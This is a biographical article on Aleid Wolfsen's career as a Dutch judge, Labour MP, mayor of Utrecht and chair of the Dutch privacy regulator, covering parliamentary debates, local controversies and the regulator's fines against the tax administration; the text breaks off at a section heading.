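# Aleid Wolfsen: judge, member of parliament, mayor of Utrecht and chair of the Dutch privacy regulator

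## From court clerk to judge and member of parliament

Aleid Wolfsen, born in Kampen in 1960, is a Dutch jurist and Labour politician. From 1 August 2016 to 1 August 2026 he chaired the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. Before that he worked in the courts, sat in parliament and was mayor of Utrecht.

| Period | Office |
|---|---|
| 1979–1994 | Posts at the prosecutor's office and the district court in Zwolle |
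| After 1994 | Ministry of Justice, including a project on reorganising the judiciary |
| 1998–2001 | Judge in Amsterdam |
| 2001–early 2002 | Vice-president of the Haarlem district court |
| May 2002–2008 | Member of the Tweede Kamer for the PvdA |
| 2008–2014 | Mayor of Utrecht |
| 2014–2016 | Chair of two government commissions, on legal aid and on the law of parenthood |
| 2016–2026 | Chair of the AP |

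The PvdA (Partij van de Arbeid), the Dutch Labour Party, was the main centre-left party during Wolfsen's years in politics. The Tweede Kamer is the directly elected lower house of parliament. Its 150 members amend and vote on bills, which then go to the Eerste Kamer, an indirectly elected senate that can accept or reject bills but not amend them.

The AP is an independent body that supervises how companies and public authorities handle personal data. Until 2016 it was called the College bescherming persoonsgegevens. Its main legal instrument is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. Wolfsen explained the thinking behind the regulation to the business journalist Philip Willems (2021), in *Grondrechten van de mens zijn ook het terrein van de rvc*. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, in force since 2009, protects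 personal data separately from privacy. People who post a great deal about themselves online give up some privacy, but they have not agreed to let strangers scrape the posts and build files from them. Wolfsen said that this requires either a law that allows it or the person's consent. He was simplifying, since the GDPR lists six grounds, including consent. He also called data protection a kind of mother of all the other fundamental rights. Eighteen years earlier, as a member of parliament, he had spoken of privacy less warmly, as one interest to weigh against others.

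### The courts

Unlike most judges, Wolfsen worked in the justice system before he earned a law degree. He started in 1979, at eighteen or nineteen, at the prosecutor's office in Zwolle. His official CV, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Mr. A. Wolfsen*, lists various posts at that office and at the Zwolle district court until 1994. Willems adds that one of his jobs in the courts was *griffier*, the clerk who records hearings and assists the judges. He studied law at the University of Groningen alongside this work and graduated in 1993.

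He then moved to the Ministry of Justice, where his roles included project leader for a reform of how the Dutch courts were organised. In 1998 he became a judge in Amsterdam. He was then vice-president of the Haarlem district court for at most a little over a year. He left in early 2002 and entered parliament that May. In 2015 he returned to the bench as a part-time deputy judge.

Wolfsen may also have been a municipal councillor in Oldebroek from 1994 to 1998. *Aleid Wolfsen*, an entry in the OpenSanctions database, lists the seat, but OpenSanctions compiles its information on public figures from other databases, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens left the seat out of his CV. The claim is plausible, since Oldebroek is a short drive from Zwolle, council seats are part-time, and the dates match a full council term. The table above omits the seat because the claim rests on a single second-hand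 entry.

### Spokesman on justice

A Dutch parliamentary group divides policy fields among its members. The spokesperson for a field reads the bills, speaks for the party in committee and in the full chamber, drafts amendments and motions, and advises colleagues how to vote. Amendments change the text of a bill, while motions are usually requests to the government, which a minister can decline even after the chamber has adopted them.

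Wolfsen's fields included justice and Antillean affairs. The Netherlands Antilles were then a self-governing country within the Kingdom, and the Tweede Kamer dealt with them largely through the budget for Kingdom Relations. His CV lists no bill or debate on Antillean affairs. His work on justice is much better documented because stenographers recorded his speeches. Seven PvdA members sat on the justice committee in December 2003, so he did not speak on every bill, but he handled two that directly concerned privacy and police powers.

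### The duty to show identification

The first came from Piet Hein Donner, the Christian Democratic minister of justice. Dutch law already required people to identify themselves in certain settings, such as public transport, football matches and the workplace. Donner wanted police officers and inspectors to be able to demand an identity document from anyone aged 14 or over whenever their duties, which included keeping public order, reasonably required it.

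Wolfsen opened the committee debate on 8 December 2003, which the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2003) records verbatim. He called the bill a reasonable means to a reasonable end. He argued that public space was becoming more anonymous and that society was therefore asking more of the police. Officers could already ask people who they were, he said, but could do nothing if they were told to get lost.

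Jan de Wit of the Socialist Party asked Wolfsen where in the bill he had found the necessity that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires for any interference with private life. Wolfsen conceded that the government had not argued the point firmly. His group had therefore looked into it and concluded that adding public order to the existing list was too small a step to breach the convention. He admitted that this was "no more than an opinion".

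Marijke Vos of GroenLinks, the green party, called that weak and asked how Wolfsen had weighed the matter. He answered that the law requires a state to show a pressing social need but gives it some latitude in judging that need, and that someone must finally decide whether public order outweighs privacy in the particular case. The PvdA had decided in favour of the bill, he said, but Vos might decide differently, and the European Court would eventually make its own judgment. His account of the law was sound, and candid for a politician, but his defence of the bill was thin because he gave no figures on how often anonymity had actually thwarted the police.

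His support came with a list of conditions, and most of them were about the people likely to bear the cost:

- He wanted the maximum fine cut from €2,250 to €225, the level he compared to failing to show a driving licence.
- The PvdA had first wanted an age limit of 16. Donner had talked it round to 14, and Wolfsen now asked for the same limit on trains, where the minister proposed 12.
- Minors and people over 65 should get an identity card free of charge.
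- A court or a complaints committee should be able to review whether a demand for papers had been justified.

He pressed hardest on what might happen to foreigners. Someone stopped without papers could turn out to be in the country unlawfully and be detained and deported. The immigration judge had no power to examine whether the original stop had been lawful. A civil or criminal court could do so, but Wolfsen said this did not happen in practice. He feared discrimination, or the appearance of it, and asked Donner to let the immigration judge examine the stop whenever the detainee requested it.

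Two days later, in the full chamber, his tone had changed. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of 10 December, Donner's own examples troubled him. The minister had talked about loitering youths who were a nuisance without committing an offence, and about onlookers at disasters. To Wolfsen, this sounded as if officers might use the power for purposes other than the one parliament was granting it for. He pointed out that the police could already order onlookers to leave, and that ignoring such an order was already a crime. Donner had also called "public order" a perfectly clear concept, citing all the books about it, but Wolfsen argued that people had written so many books because the concept was so unclear.

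Wolfsen still saw one use for the law. If a group of youths making noise in a shopping centre disturbed public order but did nothing that justified sending them away, he thought an officer should be able to find out who they were. De Wit replied that any of them without a card would then be committing an offence, where there had been none before. When Vos asked whether PvdA support was still uncertain, Wolfsen said it was, because the minister had yet to convince the party of the law's added value.

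He also tabled a motion, the *Motie van het lid Wolfsen* (2003), asking the government to give free identity cards to minors and, once only, to every Dutch citizen over 65. A card cost €28.73, and an estimated 268,000 people aged 65 and over would have to buy one, for a total of about €7.7 million for that group alone. Lousewies van der Laan of D66, a liberal party in the governing coalition, asked whether the newborn Princess Amalia would also get a free card. Wolfsen said she would, because a means test would create too much paperwork for everyone. He suggested funding the plan with tens of millions of euros that he believed were left over in the justice budget, and the chair remarked that the minister looked surprised.

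He put forward two more motions with Van der Laan. The government had promised to evaluate the law three years after it took effect, but nobody had settled what the evaluation would measure. In the *Motie van de leden Van der Laan en Wolfsen* (2003), they said it was desirable to set the criteria before the law came into force. In a second motion of the same title (2003), they argued that the duty was useful only if it helped to reduce and prevent crime, and that the criteria should measure whether it did.

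All three motions failed on 16 December. The Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer betreffende wetsvoorstel* (2003) shows that only the PvdA, the Socialist Party and GroenLinks backed the free card, and that D66 joined them on the evaluation motions. Every amendment also failed, including De Wit's amendment to lower the fine, which Wolfsen had promised to support.

The PvdA still voted for the bill, as did the three governing parties and the populist LPF. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, the three parties that explained their votes beforehand all opposed it. André Rouvoet of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, called the bill unripe and said that members had hardly managed to come up with a concrete case in which it would help. Wolfsen had made much the same complaint six days earlier. The governing parties had a majority without the PvdA, which supported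 the bill even though it contained none of the changes the party had voted for.

### Demanding data from third parties

The second bill was more technical and arguably reached further. It gave police and prosecutors a general power to demand data about people from whoever held it, such as banks, insurers, shops or associations. In the Tweede Kamer debate of 27 October 2004, Wolfsen started from the principles that powers may go further for more serious offences and that more intrusive powers need approval from a higher authority. He ranked the judge above the prosecutor, but when a Christian Democrat questioned this, he settled for calling the judge a reviewing authority.

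The bill followed roughly that logic, with three tiers:

1. An investigating officer could demand identifying data, such as name and address.
2. A prosecutor could demand other data.
3. Sensitive data, for instance on religion, health or sexual preference, required a judge's prior approval and an urgent need in the investigation.

Wolfsen thought this was a good structure and better than the existing practice, in which investigators often asked companies to cooperate voluntarily and let them decide what to hand over.

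But Wolfsen saw that prosecutors could learn from second-tier data what the third tier was meant to protect by requiring a judge's approval. He told the chamber that if he obtained the bank records of Laetitia Griffith, the spokeswoman of the liberal VVD, he would know at once which party and church she belonged to and whether she had health complaints. He asked whether the written demand would tell recipients that they could remove such details. Griffith answered that investigators need not use what they had not asked for. Wolfsen found that too general, and insisted on a judge's review whenever an investigation was likely to turn up sensitive data.

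He also asked Donner whether data from a criminal file could end up in the counter-terrorism "infobox", a pool of intelligence on suspects, and who checked that prosecutors used the power properly. The bill also covered data that a company had not yet received, for periods of four weeks that the prosecutor could renew without limit. Wolfsen proposed that a judge look at the case after three or four renewals.

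Wolfsen's position lay between those of De Wit, who rejected the bill outright, and the Christian Democrat Van Fessem, who complained of too much deference to privacy. De Wit gave the example of playing football with a suspect and having his own bank records obtained because of it, without ever finding out. Wolfsen challenged Van Fessem to name the clause he would change. The bill became law in 2005.

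### Data retention

The largest privacy dispute of that parliament was over a European plan to make telecom companies store everyone's traffic data. Wolfsen was a member of the justice committee, but his colleague Nebahat Albayrak spoke for the PvdA in the debate of 5 October 2005, as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2005) shows. She did not oppose retention in principle, provided Europe harmonised what companies kept, for how long, and who could access the data for which purpose. But she did not think a study commissioned on the subject had shown the need for a broad general duty to store data, and she wanted telephone and internet data treated separately.

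In the same debate, De Wit quoted a sharper objection from Jacob Kohnstamm, the chair of the data protection authority, whom Wolfsen would succeed in 2016. Kohnstamm had called the plan an enormous step, because the state would no longer start from suspicion of a person and would store data simply to make later investigations easier.

In 2006 the PvdA group voted for a D66 motion telling the government not to agree to the plan. According to the trade magazine Computable, the motion passed, but Donner refused to carry it out because he would look like an unreliable partner to his European colleagues. Since this was a party vote, it is weak evidence of Wolfsen's own view. The closest guide to his view is his 2004 speech, in which he accepted wide powers to collect data and wanted a judge closely involved.

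He left the Tweede Kamer to become mayor of Utrecht. OpenSanctions dates the end of his membership to 2007 and his official CV at the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens dates it to 2008, but neither gives a day. The CV is the more reliable source, and he also took office in Utrecht in 2008. A departure around the turn of the year would explain both dates.

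## Mayor of Utrecht and chair of two government commissions, 2008 to 2016

In the Netherlands, the Crown appoints mayors for six years, on the nomination of the minister of home affairs, who normally follows the municipal council's recommendation.

Utrecht's council recorded in its minutes the steps it took to find Wolfsen's successor (Gemeenteraad Utrecht, 2013). After hearing from residents, the chief prosecutor and the district police chief, it adopted a profile of the mayor it wanted. The minister then advertised the vacancy, and 26 people applied. A committee of councillors invited eight of them to a secret location, saw four a second time and advised the council, which voted in a closed session.

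A Dutch mayor chairs both the city council and the city's executive but has little say over most policy. The aldermen, who make up the rest of the executive and come from the council's majority, run most of it. The mayor is responsible for public order and safety, where he has a good deal of power. He can issue emergency orders, and he discusses police work with the police chief and the public prosecutor in a regular meeting known as the *driehoek*, or triangle.

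### The referendum of October 2007

From 2001 a council could also ask residents which of two candidates should top its recommendation. The vote was advisory and counted only if at least 30% of the electorate turned out.

Utrecht held a referendum on its next mayor in October 2007. The council shortlisted Wolfsen and Ralph Pans, both of the PvdA. The Socialist Party and the local party Leefbaar Utrecht called the choice a "vote about nothing", according to DutchNews' *Utrecht's new mayor will be Labour*. DutchNews' *Utrecht referendum for mayor flops* reports that others objected that both men were white. It also reports that about 9% of voters turned out and over 60% of them chose Wolfsen, which means that roughly 6% of the electorate voted for him.

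The result was invalid, but Wolfsen could still be appointed because the voters had never had the power to decide. He took office in 2008. Near the end of his term, he told Anton Stam in the interview *Small Changes to Make Utrecht a Better Place* that he had always wanted to be a mayor and was "quite proud" of his victory.

The vote helped to end mayoral referendums in the Netherlands. A week later Kees van der Staaij of the SGP, a small Calvinist party, told the Tweede Kamer that the vote had been a fiasco. The government soon proposed abolishing such referendums. Its explanatory memorandum, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Gemeentewet* (2008), lists all eight held since 2002. Utrecht's turnout, 9.3%, was by far the lowest. The government argued that the referendum itself was flawed, because a mayor is supposed to be impartial and depends on the aldermen to get anything done, so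 candidates cannot campaign on a programme and voters have little to choose between.

Some members of the Tweede Kamer blamed the shortlists instead, because two of the three referendums that missed the threshold had offered only PvdA candidates. They had a point, but the shortlist cannot fully explain the low turnout in Utrecht. The other two failed referendums, in Zoetermeer and Eindhoven, drew more than a quarter of the electorate, and one of them also offered only PvdA candidates.

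### The pulped newspaper

Wolfsen's first serious trouble as mayor came in April 2009, over his housing expenses. Dutch mayors have to live in their municipality, and Wolfsen had an apartment in Amsterdam when he was appointed. He spent his first weeks in a Utrecht guesthouse, then rented a small furnished apartment for €1,600 a month. For thirteen months he claimed 90% of that rent from the city as boarding costs. Kees van Oosten, a persistent local critic of the city government, obtained the claims under the freedom of information act.

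Ons Utrecht, a free local newspaper, asked Twan Tak, an emeritus professor of administrative law in Maastricht, about Wolfsen's expenses. Tak thought Wolfsen should repay about €17,000. He read the rule on boarding costs as applying only to mayors who did not yet have any housing in their municipality, even temporary housing. Under that reading, Wolfsen could claim the guesthouse and his travel from Amsterdam, but his right to boarding costs ended once he rented an apartment. After that he could have used a separate allowance for double housing costs, worth €1,088 over four months.

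The figures roughly fit. Ninety percent of €1,600 is €1,440 a month, or €18,720 over thirteen months. Subtracting the €1,088 leaves €17,632, slightly more than Tak's round number.

The ministry of home affairs read the rule differently from Tak. In a letter of February 2009 the minister, Guusje ter Horst, wrote that boarding costs could include the rent of a temporary apartment. Tak replied that a minister cannot change the meaning of a rule years after it took effect, and that interpreting the law is up to the courts. He also noted that the city, in its letter approving Wolfsen's claims for 2008, had described the rule as covering mayors who lacked even temporary housing.

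Wolfsen was furious. He told the paper that Tak did not know the rules and that he himself had applied them correctly. The ministry had advised the city by email, before his installation, that the rent of a temporary home could qualify. He admitted one small mistake, registering as a resident of Utrecht only in June 2008. He said he could have claimed for regular trips to Amsterdam but had not, and asked whether anyone thought he slept in another person's bed for pleasure.

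Wolfsen also objected to there being a story at all. He said that nobody on the council or in the executive was making an issue of the claims, so he could only see the coverage as a deliberate attempt to cast a shadow over him. Earlier that year the mayor of Den Helder had resigned over payments of €3,000 a month towards the mortgage on his Rotterdam home, and Wolfsen feared that people would link the two cases.

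The article, which included these replies at length, was ready for the edition of 15 April. According to DutchNews' *MPs want clear rules on mayoral expenses* (2009), Wolfsen stopped its publication and all 120,000 printed copies were pulped. The editor said that Wolfsen had threatened to withdraw the city's advertising unless the article was dropped. A mayor has no legal authority over a newspaper, but this one was free and depended on advertising, including the city's.

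This did far more damage than the expenses. The story he had wanted to keep out of a local paper became national news, and members of parliament from across the political spectrum demanded clear rules on what mayors could claim. In an emergency council debate, Wolfsen called press freedom one of the foundations of democracy and said he was very sorry if he had in any way given the impression of wanting to tamper with it. His apology left open whether he had made the threat the editor described.

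Martin Bosma and Hero Brinkman of the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party, questioned the government. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bosma en Brinkman* (2009) records the answers that Ronald Plasterk, the minister responsible for the media, gave on 27 April, also on behalf of Ter Horst. Asked whether threatening an advertising boycott was a proper way to influence reporting, he replied with a plain no. Asked how he would prevent a repetition, he quoted Wolfsen's statement of regret. He also wrote that the city was responsible for the payment and that the payment complied with the rules as the ministry had set them out.

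Wolfsen could fairly take that last answer as support, but it did not settle Tak's objection, because Plasterk judged the payment by the ministry's own explanation, which Tak disputed. The ministry's early email is better evidence that Wolfsen acted in good faith than that the payment was legal. Tak partly conceded Wolfsen's good faith when he said he could almost understand why Wolfsen felt covered, though he thought a lawyer and former judge should have known better.

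(A later news item, DutchNews' *Hunt is on for a new Utrecht mayor*, places the newspaper affair in 2008. The parliamentary questions and the date on the edition both put it in April 2009.)

Wolfsen later defended the freedom of information act, which had been used to expose his claims. Piet Hein Donner, the former justice minister and by then minister of home affairs, wanted to restrict the act because he thought people abused it, and the association of Dutch municipalities agreed. A D66 councillor in Utrecht tabled a motion distancing the city from that position. Gemeente.nu's *Utrecht neemt afstand van Wob-standpunt VNG* reports that Wolfsen backed the motion at once. He said information requests could be awkward and took up officials' time, but were part of a properly functioning democracy.

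### The couple in Leidsche Rijn

The second affair concerned public safety, the core of a mayor's job. From 2007 to 2010 a gay couple lived in Leidsche Rijn, a large new district in the west of the city, where local youths insulted and threatened them and damaged their property. The two men reported criminal damage eight times between the summer of 2009 and 2010, according to DutchNews' *Gay couple driven from their home take action against council, police*. They eventually sold their house at a large loss and moved away.

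Two members of parliament from Wolfsen's own party raised the case in June 2010. Ernst Hirsch Ballin, then minister of both justice and home affairs, replied the following month in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kuiken en Spekman* (2010). He said the harassment happened covertly, which made it hard to gather evidence, link it to particular people and find witnesses willing to talk. He added that much of it was not a crime, and for that behaviour he referred to the city's role and the mayor's responsibility for public order.

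Hirsch Ballin then listed what Utrecht had done, based on what Wolfsen had told him:

- City officials and police had visited the couple at home, and both had given them a permanent contact person.
- The police were investigating the damage.
- The neighbourhood officer had spoken to parents of youths who were probably involved.
- Street coaches, who had worked in the district since February 2010, had added the address to their rounds.

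Other measures were still to come, including extra activities for children and patrols by local parents. The list was respectable, but it came from the authority under criticism, and much of it was no use to people who had already decided to move. Kaiser (2013), in *Kroniek over het jaar 2012*, a chronicle of events in the city, says bluntly that the authorities hardly acted at first.

In 2011 it emerged that the city had destroyed the files of the 2009 triangle meetings, at which the mayor, the police and the prosecutor had discussed the case. Wolfsen explained this to the council on 8 September, and Donner summarised the explanation in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Brinkman en Van Klaveren* (2011). City staff could destroy such papers one year after they had ceased to matter, but needed permission from the municipal archive. The archive had given a standing permission in 2002.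 It lapsed in 2006, when the city adopted a new list of what to keep, but the staff apparently did not realise. They destroyed the papers in early 2011 without asking, so nobody checked whether they still mattered.

They plainly did, since the case had been before parliament only months earlier. But Wolfsen described a clerical failure, and the public prosecution service saw no grounds to suspect a crime.

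In a long council debate that September, Wolfsen admitted that he, the police and the prosecution service had not worked together properly to help the couple, and he kept his post, as DutchNews' *Utrecht mayor keeps job despite row over gay couple* reports. This admission was more direct than the one he had made about the newspaper, and it addressed the central problem, because the triangle exists to bring those three parties together.

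The PVV still wanted Wolfsen dismissed, and its members asked Donner whether this should happen immediately even if the mayor still had the council's confidence. Donner answered that the council was primarily responsible for judging him. In a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, Joram van Klaveren of the PVV pointed out that a council cannot itself dismiss a mayor. He defended an amendment that would let the minister intervene even when a council majority wanted to keep the mayor, and gave Wolfsen as his example.

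The couple meanwhile sought compensation from the city and the police, at first about €40,000. The city offered €35,000 in 2011, but by then the couple wanted €60,000 and went to court. DutchNews' *Utrecht reaches financial settlement with bullied gay pair* reports that the two sides settled in August 2012 for an undisclosed amount. According to Kaiser, the city, the police and the prosecution service all contributed.

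In his New Year's speech for 2012, Wolfsen promised a stricter approach to groups of youths known as the "untouchables". A few months later he helped to present an app that gay people could use to report abuse and violence.

### Evacuation, closure and threats

Wolfsen also used his public-order powers as mayor in July 2012, when residents of Kanaleneiland, a district of post-war flats, had to leave their homes because of asbestos. Kaiser reports that at the end of the month workers were still preparing to remove the asbestos from two stairwells on the Marco Pololaan, with permission from the labour inspectorate, and the first 20 to 25 households had only just moved into temporary lodgings.

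The other was the closure in 2013 of the Zandpad, the city's prostitution zone, which cost the sex workers there their place of work.

Wolfsen told Stam that he also worked on the plan for a tram line between the central station and the university campus, which had been stuck for years because the original route ran through the old centre. He and others involved in the project once tried to take the number 12 bus to the campus at eight in the morning and barely squeezed in. The city then chose a route around the centre.

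In 2011 the police increased Wolfsen's protection after a threat from an unemployed man whose benefits had been stopped. According to DutchNews' *Increased security for Utrecht mayor following threats* (2012), he received extra protection again in August 2012 after new threats aimed at him as mayor, but the police would disclose little about them. When he ran a ten-kilometre race through the city that September, at least four bodyguards ran with him.

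### No second term

On 1 May 2013 Wolfsen announced that he would not seek a second term. He had no new job lined up and wanted more time for family and friends. In a letter to the council he called his six years a "fine time". He had survived three motions of no confidence, including one over the newspaper in 2009, according to NL Times' *Mayor Utrecht Steps Down* (2013).

He had been undecided when he spoke to Stam a few months earlier. The controversies may have influenced his decision, but he did not give them as his reason, and he served out his term.

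In his last months as mayor, Wolfsen chaired the meeting of 5 November 2013 at which the council announced its choice of successor, Jan van Zanen of the VVD. The Gemeenteraad Utrecht minutes contain a few friendly words about Wolfsen. The speaker for the PvdA, Wolfsen's own party, hoped that Van Zanen would be a mayor for all the people of Utrecht, as Wolfsen had been, and mentioned humane shelter for undocumented migrants. The GroenLinks speaker joked that such a secretive procedure almost put her group in favour of an elected mayor.

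### Legal aid and the law of parenthood

Wolfsen next chaired two government commissions, both on areas of law where political progress had stalled. This work suited his background as a judge and justice spokesman better than being mayor had.

Wolfsen's first commission examined subsidised legal aid, under which the state pays part of the lawyer's bill for people on low incomes. The government wanted to cut the cost, and the Eerste Kamer had resisted. The commission had to find out why spending had risen and propose how to renew the system. It reported in November 2015 and recommended more help at an early stage, so that fewer disputes would reach a lawyer or a court.

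The Dutch bar association set up its own committee before the outcome was known. Chaired by Tom Barkhuysen, a lawyer and professor in Leiden, it argued against further cuts. Both committees' sponsors had a financial interest in the conclusions, because the government paid for legal aid and the bar's members earned money from it.

Wolfsen's second assignment was to chair the State Commission on parenthood, which had to advise on whether family law still fitted the ways people were having and raising children. The commission published its report, with 68 recommendations, in December 2016. By then Wolfsen had been chair of the AP for four months.

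The commission's most striking proposal was to let a child have up to four legal parents, where Dutch law allowed two. This would cover, for instance, a female couple and a male couple who decide to have a child together. Under the existing law, at least two of the four could not be legal parents, however much they did to raise the child. Legal parenthood determines matters such as inheritance and nationality. The commission wanted the adults to agree on their arrangements before conception and submit them to a court.

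Legislation came slowly. By early 2026, more than nine years after the report, a bill was out for public consultation.

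## Chair of the Dutch privacy regulator, 2016 to 2026

Wolfsen succeeded Jacob Kohnstamm, who had led the AP for twelve years, as its chair on 1 August 2016. Computable reported at the time that he already knew the organisation a little from sitting on its advisory council. A decade later, Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*, called the appointment purely political and wrote that Wolfsen had arrived without much knowledge of privacy law. The criticism has some basis, since his party, the PvdA, was in government in 2016 and he was not a data protection specialist. But he had been a judge and had handled bills on police access to data, and the law requires a qualified jurist rather than a privacy expert.

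### Appointment and independence

Article 7 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR sets the rules for the AP's membership. According to the text of the bill on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official gazette site, the AP has a chair and at most two other members. The Crown appoints them on the minister's nomination. The chair must meet the requirements for becoming a district court judge and serves five years, renewable once. The act dates from 2018, but Wolfsen's first appointment, under the older law, was also for five years. Computable reported that the cabinet agreed in 2021 to give him a second and final term.

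The AP needs protection from the government because it supervises ministries, including the justice ministry, which nominates its chair and funds it. A minister cannot set policy rules for the AP or annul its decisions. The rules for disciplining and dismissing judges also apply to the chair, and the Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026) updated them. A decree in the Staatsblad (2019) requires a minister who does not want to propose a chair for a second term to say so in writing at least six months before the first one ends.

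The government can still apply pressure through the chair's reappointment and the AP's budget. It did not use the first against Wolfsen, whom the cabinet reappointed a year after the AP published a very damaging report on the tax administration.

### From complaint to fine

On 5 October 2023, Wolfsen testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services. He said that many of the AP's cases start with a complaint, and that most of those never become an investigation. If someone cannot get access to their own file, for instance, an AP employee may ring the organisation and explain the law (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023).

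The AP can also investigate, after a complaint or on its own initiative. Its inspectors can enter premises, search computer systems and demand documents. They write up their findings, the organisation responds, and the AP decides whether to impose a fine, an order backed by penalty payments, or both. The organisation can file an objection with the AP, then appeal to the district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for these cases.

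Before the GDPR applied, the AP rarely imposed fines. It could fine an offender at most €820,000, and generally had to give a warning first or show intent or gross negligence. Since May 2018 the maximum has been €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and ordinary carelessness is enough for a fine. Wolfsen told the inquiry that this had made breaking privacy law a criminal offence, which was imprecise because the fines are administrative. He compared the earlier situation to a law that made stealing cars unlawful but set no punishment, so that a thief who got caught would only have to give the car back.

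Wolfsen said the AP had deliberately put its early effort into explaining the law, with courses, visits to ministries and a roadshow with the employers' federation VNO-NCW. It did not issue fines at first.

The GDPR also gave the AP more work. The number of bills it reviewed rose from about 35 a year to more than 100. It received about 20,000 reports of data breaches a year and hundreds of permit applications, and people anywhere in the EU could complain to it about companies with their head office in the Netherlands.

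### Staff, money and backlogs

| Year | Staff or budget |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 75 posts |
| 2023 | About 250 posts |
| 2025 | About €49 million a year, double the level of five years earlier |
| 2026 | €59.9 million |
| 2027 | €56.8 million (planned) |
| 2030 | €49.4 million (planned) |
| Wolfsen's target | 600 to 700 posts and about €100 million a year |

Wolfsen was already asking for €100 million a year in 2021. He told the inquiry that the AP had calculated its needs three times, with help from outside firms, and that the latest figure was only enough to do the basic work properly. He said that, as a former member of parliament, he disliked organisations that exaggerated their needs.

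He described serious backlogs at the AP, which had cut its telephone service to two hours a day, four days a week. People who filed a complaint waited six to nine months before anyone started on it, and companies could wait five to seven years for permission to exchange data. Asked whether the AP had been able to do enough investigations on its own initiative, he said no, noted that he was under oath, and called the amount "wholly insufficient".

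Complaint numbers are a poor measure of how serious privacy problems were. The AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75% more than in 2024, according to *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (Gore-Langton, 2026), which implies about 7,700 in 2024. In 2023, however, Wolfsen said that the usual number was 15,000 to 25,000 a year, and that it had fallen in 2022 because the AP had largely closed its complaints desk. The totals therefore depend partly on how easy the AP is to reach, and they may not count the same things every year. Wolfsen attributed the 2025 rise to growing awareness of privacy rights and to people knowing how to find the AP.

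According to Gore-Langton, the AP stepped in on about a third of those complaints, usually by explaining the rules or helping to settle the matter. It carried out 29 deeper investigations into Dutch organisations, about one for every 465 complaints and tips.

Wolfsen argued for more money, and the parliamentary inquiry also recommended a higher budget for the regulator. The government increased it, though never to anywhere close to €100 million. The budget published in September 2026, weeks after he left, starts to reverse the growth.

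### The tax administration

The AP's most important investigation under Wolfsen concerned the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay large sums. The AP examined whether the benefits office had used people's nationality unlawfully.

The AP nearly missed the case. In 2017 a woman told it that she suspected the tax administration was taking such an interest in her because of her second nationality or her background, but she could not prove it. The tax administration told the AP that it held no data on second nationalities, and the AP at first concluded that there was nothing to find. The woman was unhappy about this, and an experienced member of staff told Wolfsen that he did not trust it either. Wolfsen told him to look into it, and later told the inquiry that there would have been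 no investigation without the woman.

Inspectors then went into the systems and found the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch people. Municipalities had recorded it until 2014 and passed it on, and nobody had deleted it. Wolfsen listed three separate violations:

- The benefits office held data on second nationality that it did not need for childcare benefits.
- Its risk model used whether an applicant was Dutch to help select people for checks, although foreigners could also qualify for the benefit.
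- Staff used nationality when they searched for organised fraud, and made monthly printouts of applications by nationality.

The second and third were discrimination as well as a breach of privacy law. Wolfsen rejected the defence that the model dated from a different time, since discrimination had been just as unlawful in 2013. He also mildly criticised his own report. The AP had borrowed the term "improper" from the national ombudsman to describe the discrimination, and he said he would now rely directly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

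The AP fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported.

A second investigation covered the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), the tax administration's database of suspected fraudsters. This time journalists at Trouw and RTL found it first, in February 2020. It held about half a million entries on 244,273 people and more than 85,000 organisations, including more than 7,000 victims of the benefits scandal. Some entries were unchecked tips, and Wolfsen compared the database to a gossip version of a blacklist. People on the list could be refused a repayment plan. Over 5,000 employees had access, and staff could export the data to spreadsheets without any record of who received them. The database had no legal basis, and in April 2022 the AP fined the tax administration a further €3.7 million for it.

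Problems at the tax administration continued after both fines. Shortly before the hearing, news broke that it was still using another risk system, which it was supposed to have switched off in 2018. Wolfsen said he was gloomy about the organisation. He praised its political leadership, especially the former state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen, but thought its culture of sharing everything with everyone would take years to change.

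These cases are also his best argument for a larger AP. From 2017 to 2023, the AP received fewer than 200 complaints about the tax administration and the main social security bodies combined, because hardly anyone knew what these bodies were doing with their data. A regulator that only responded to complaints would therefore have missed most of these practices.

### Telling parliament that a law is unlawful

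Wolfsen told the inquiry that when he arrived, he found a small and vulnerable organisation with a lot of knowledge and a sense of powerlessness. Staff would tell a ministry that a bill could not pass in its current form, and the ministry would listen politely and do little. He concluded that the advice was sometimes too friendly, and that the AP should write more sharply and go to ministers and parliament sooner.

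He did this with a bill that let partnerships of police, prosecutors, municipalities and in some cases banks pool data to fight fraud and organised crime. The AP objected three times, which Wolfsen said had not happened before in his time, and finally advised the Eerste Kamer to reject the bill. He thought it set far too few criteria for whom the partnerships could investigate. The minister promised to add limits by decree, but Wolfsen found it odd to pass an unlawful law and repair it with rules that a minister could later loosen. He also objected that the bill did not require prior approval by a judge, a safeguard he had pressed for as a member of parliament in 2004. The Eerste Kamer passed the bill in 2024.

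Wolfsen argued that the AP's opinions on bills were judgments on whether the bills were lawful, and that if parliament passed an unlawful one, the AP could refuse to apply it and stop the data processing. EU law does take precedence over Dutch law, but the courts can overrule the AP on what EU law requires.

The Council of State usually has that last word, which made Wolfsen uneasy. One of its divisions advises on bills and had approved this one, and if the AP ever tried to stop the processing, another division would judge that decision.

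### Secret research into Muslim communities

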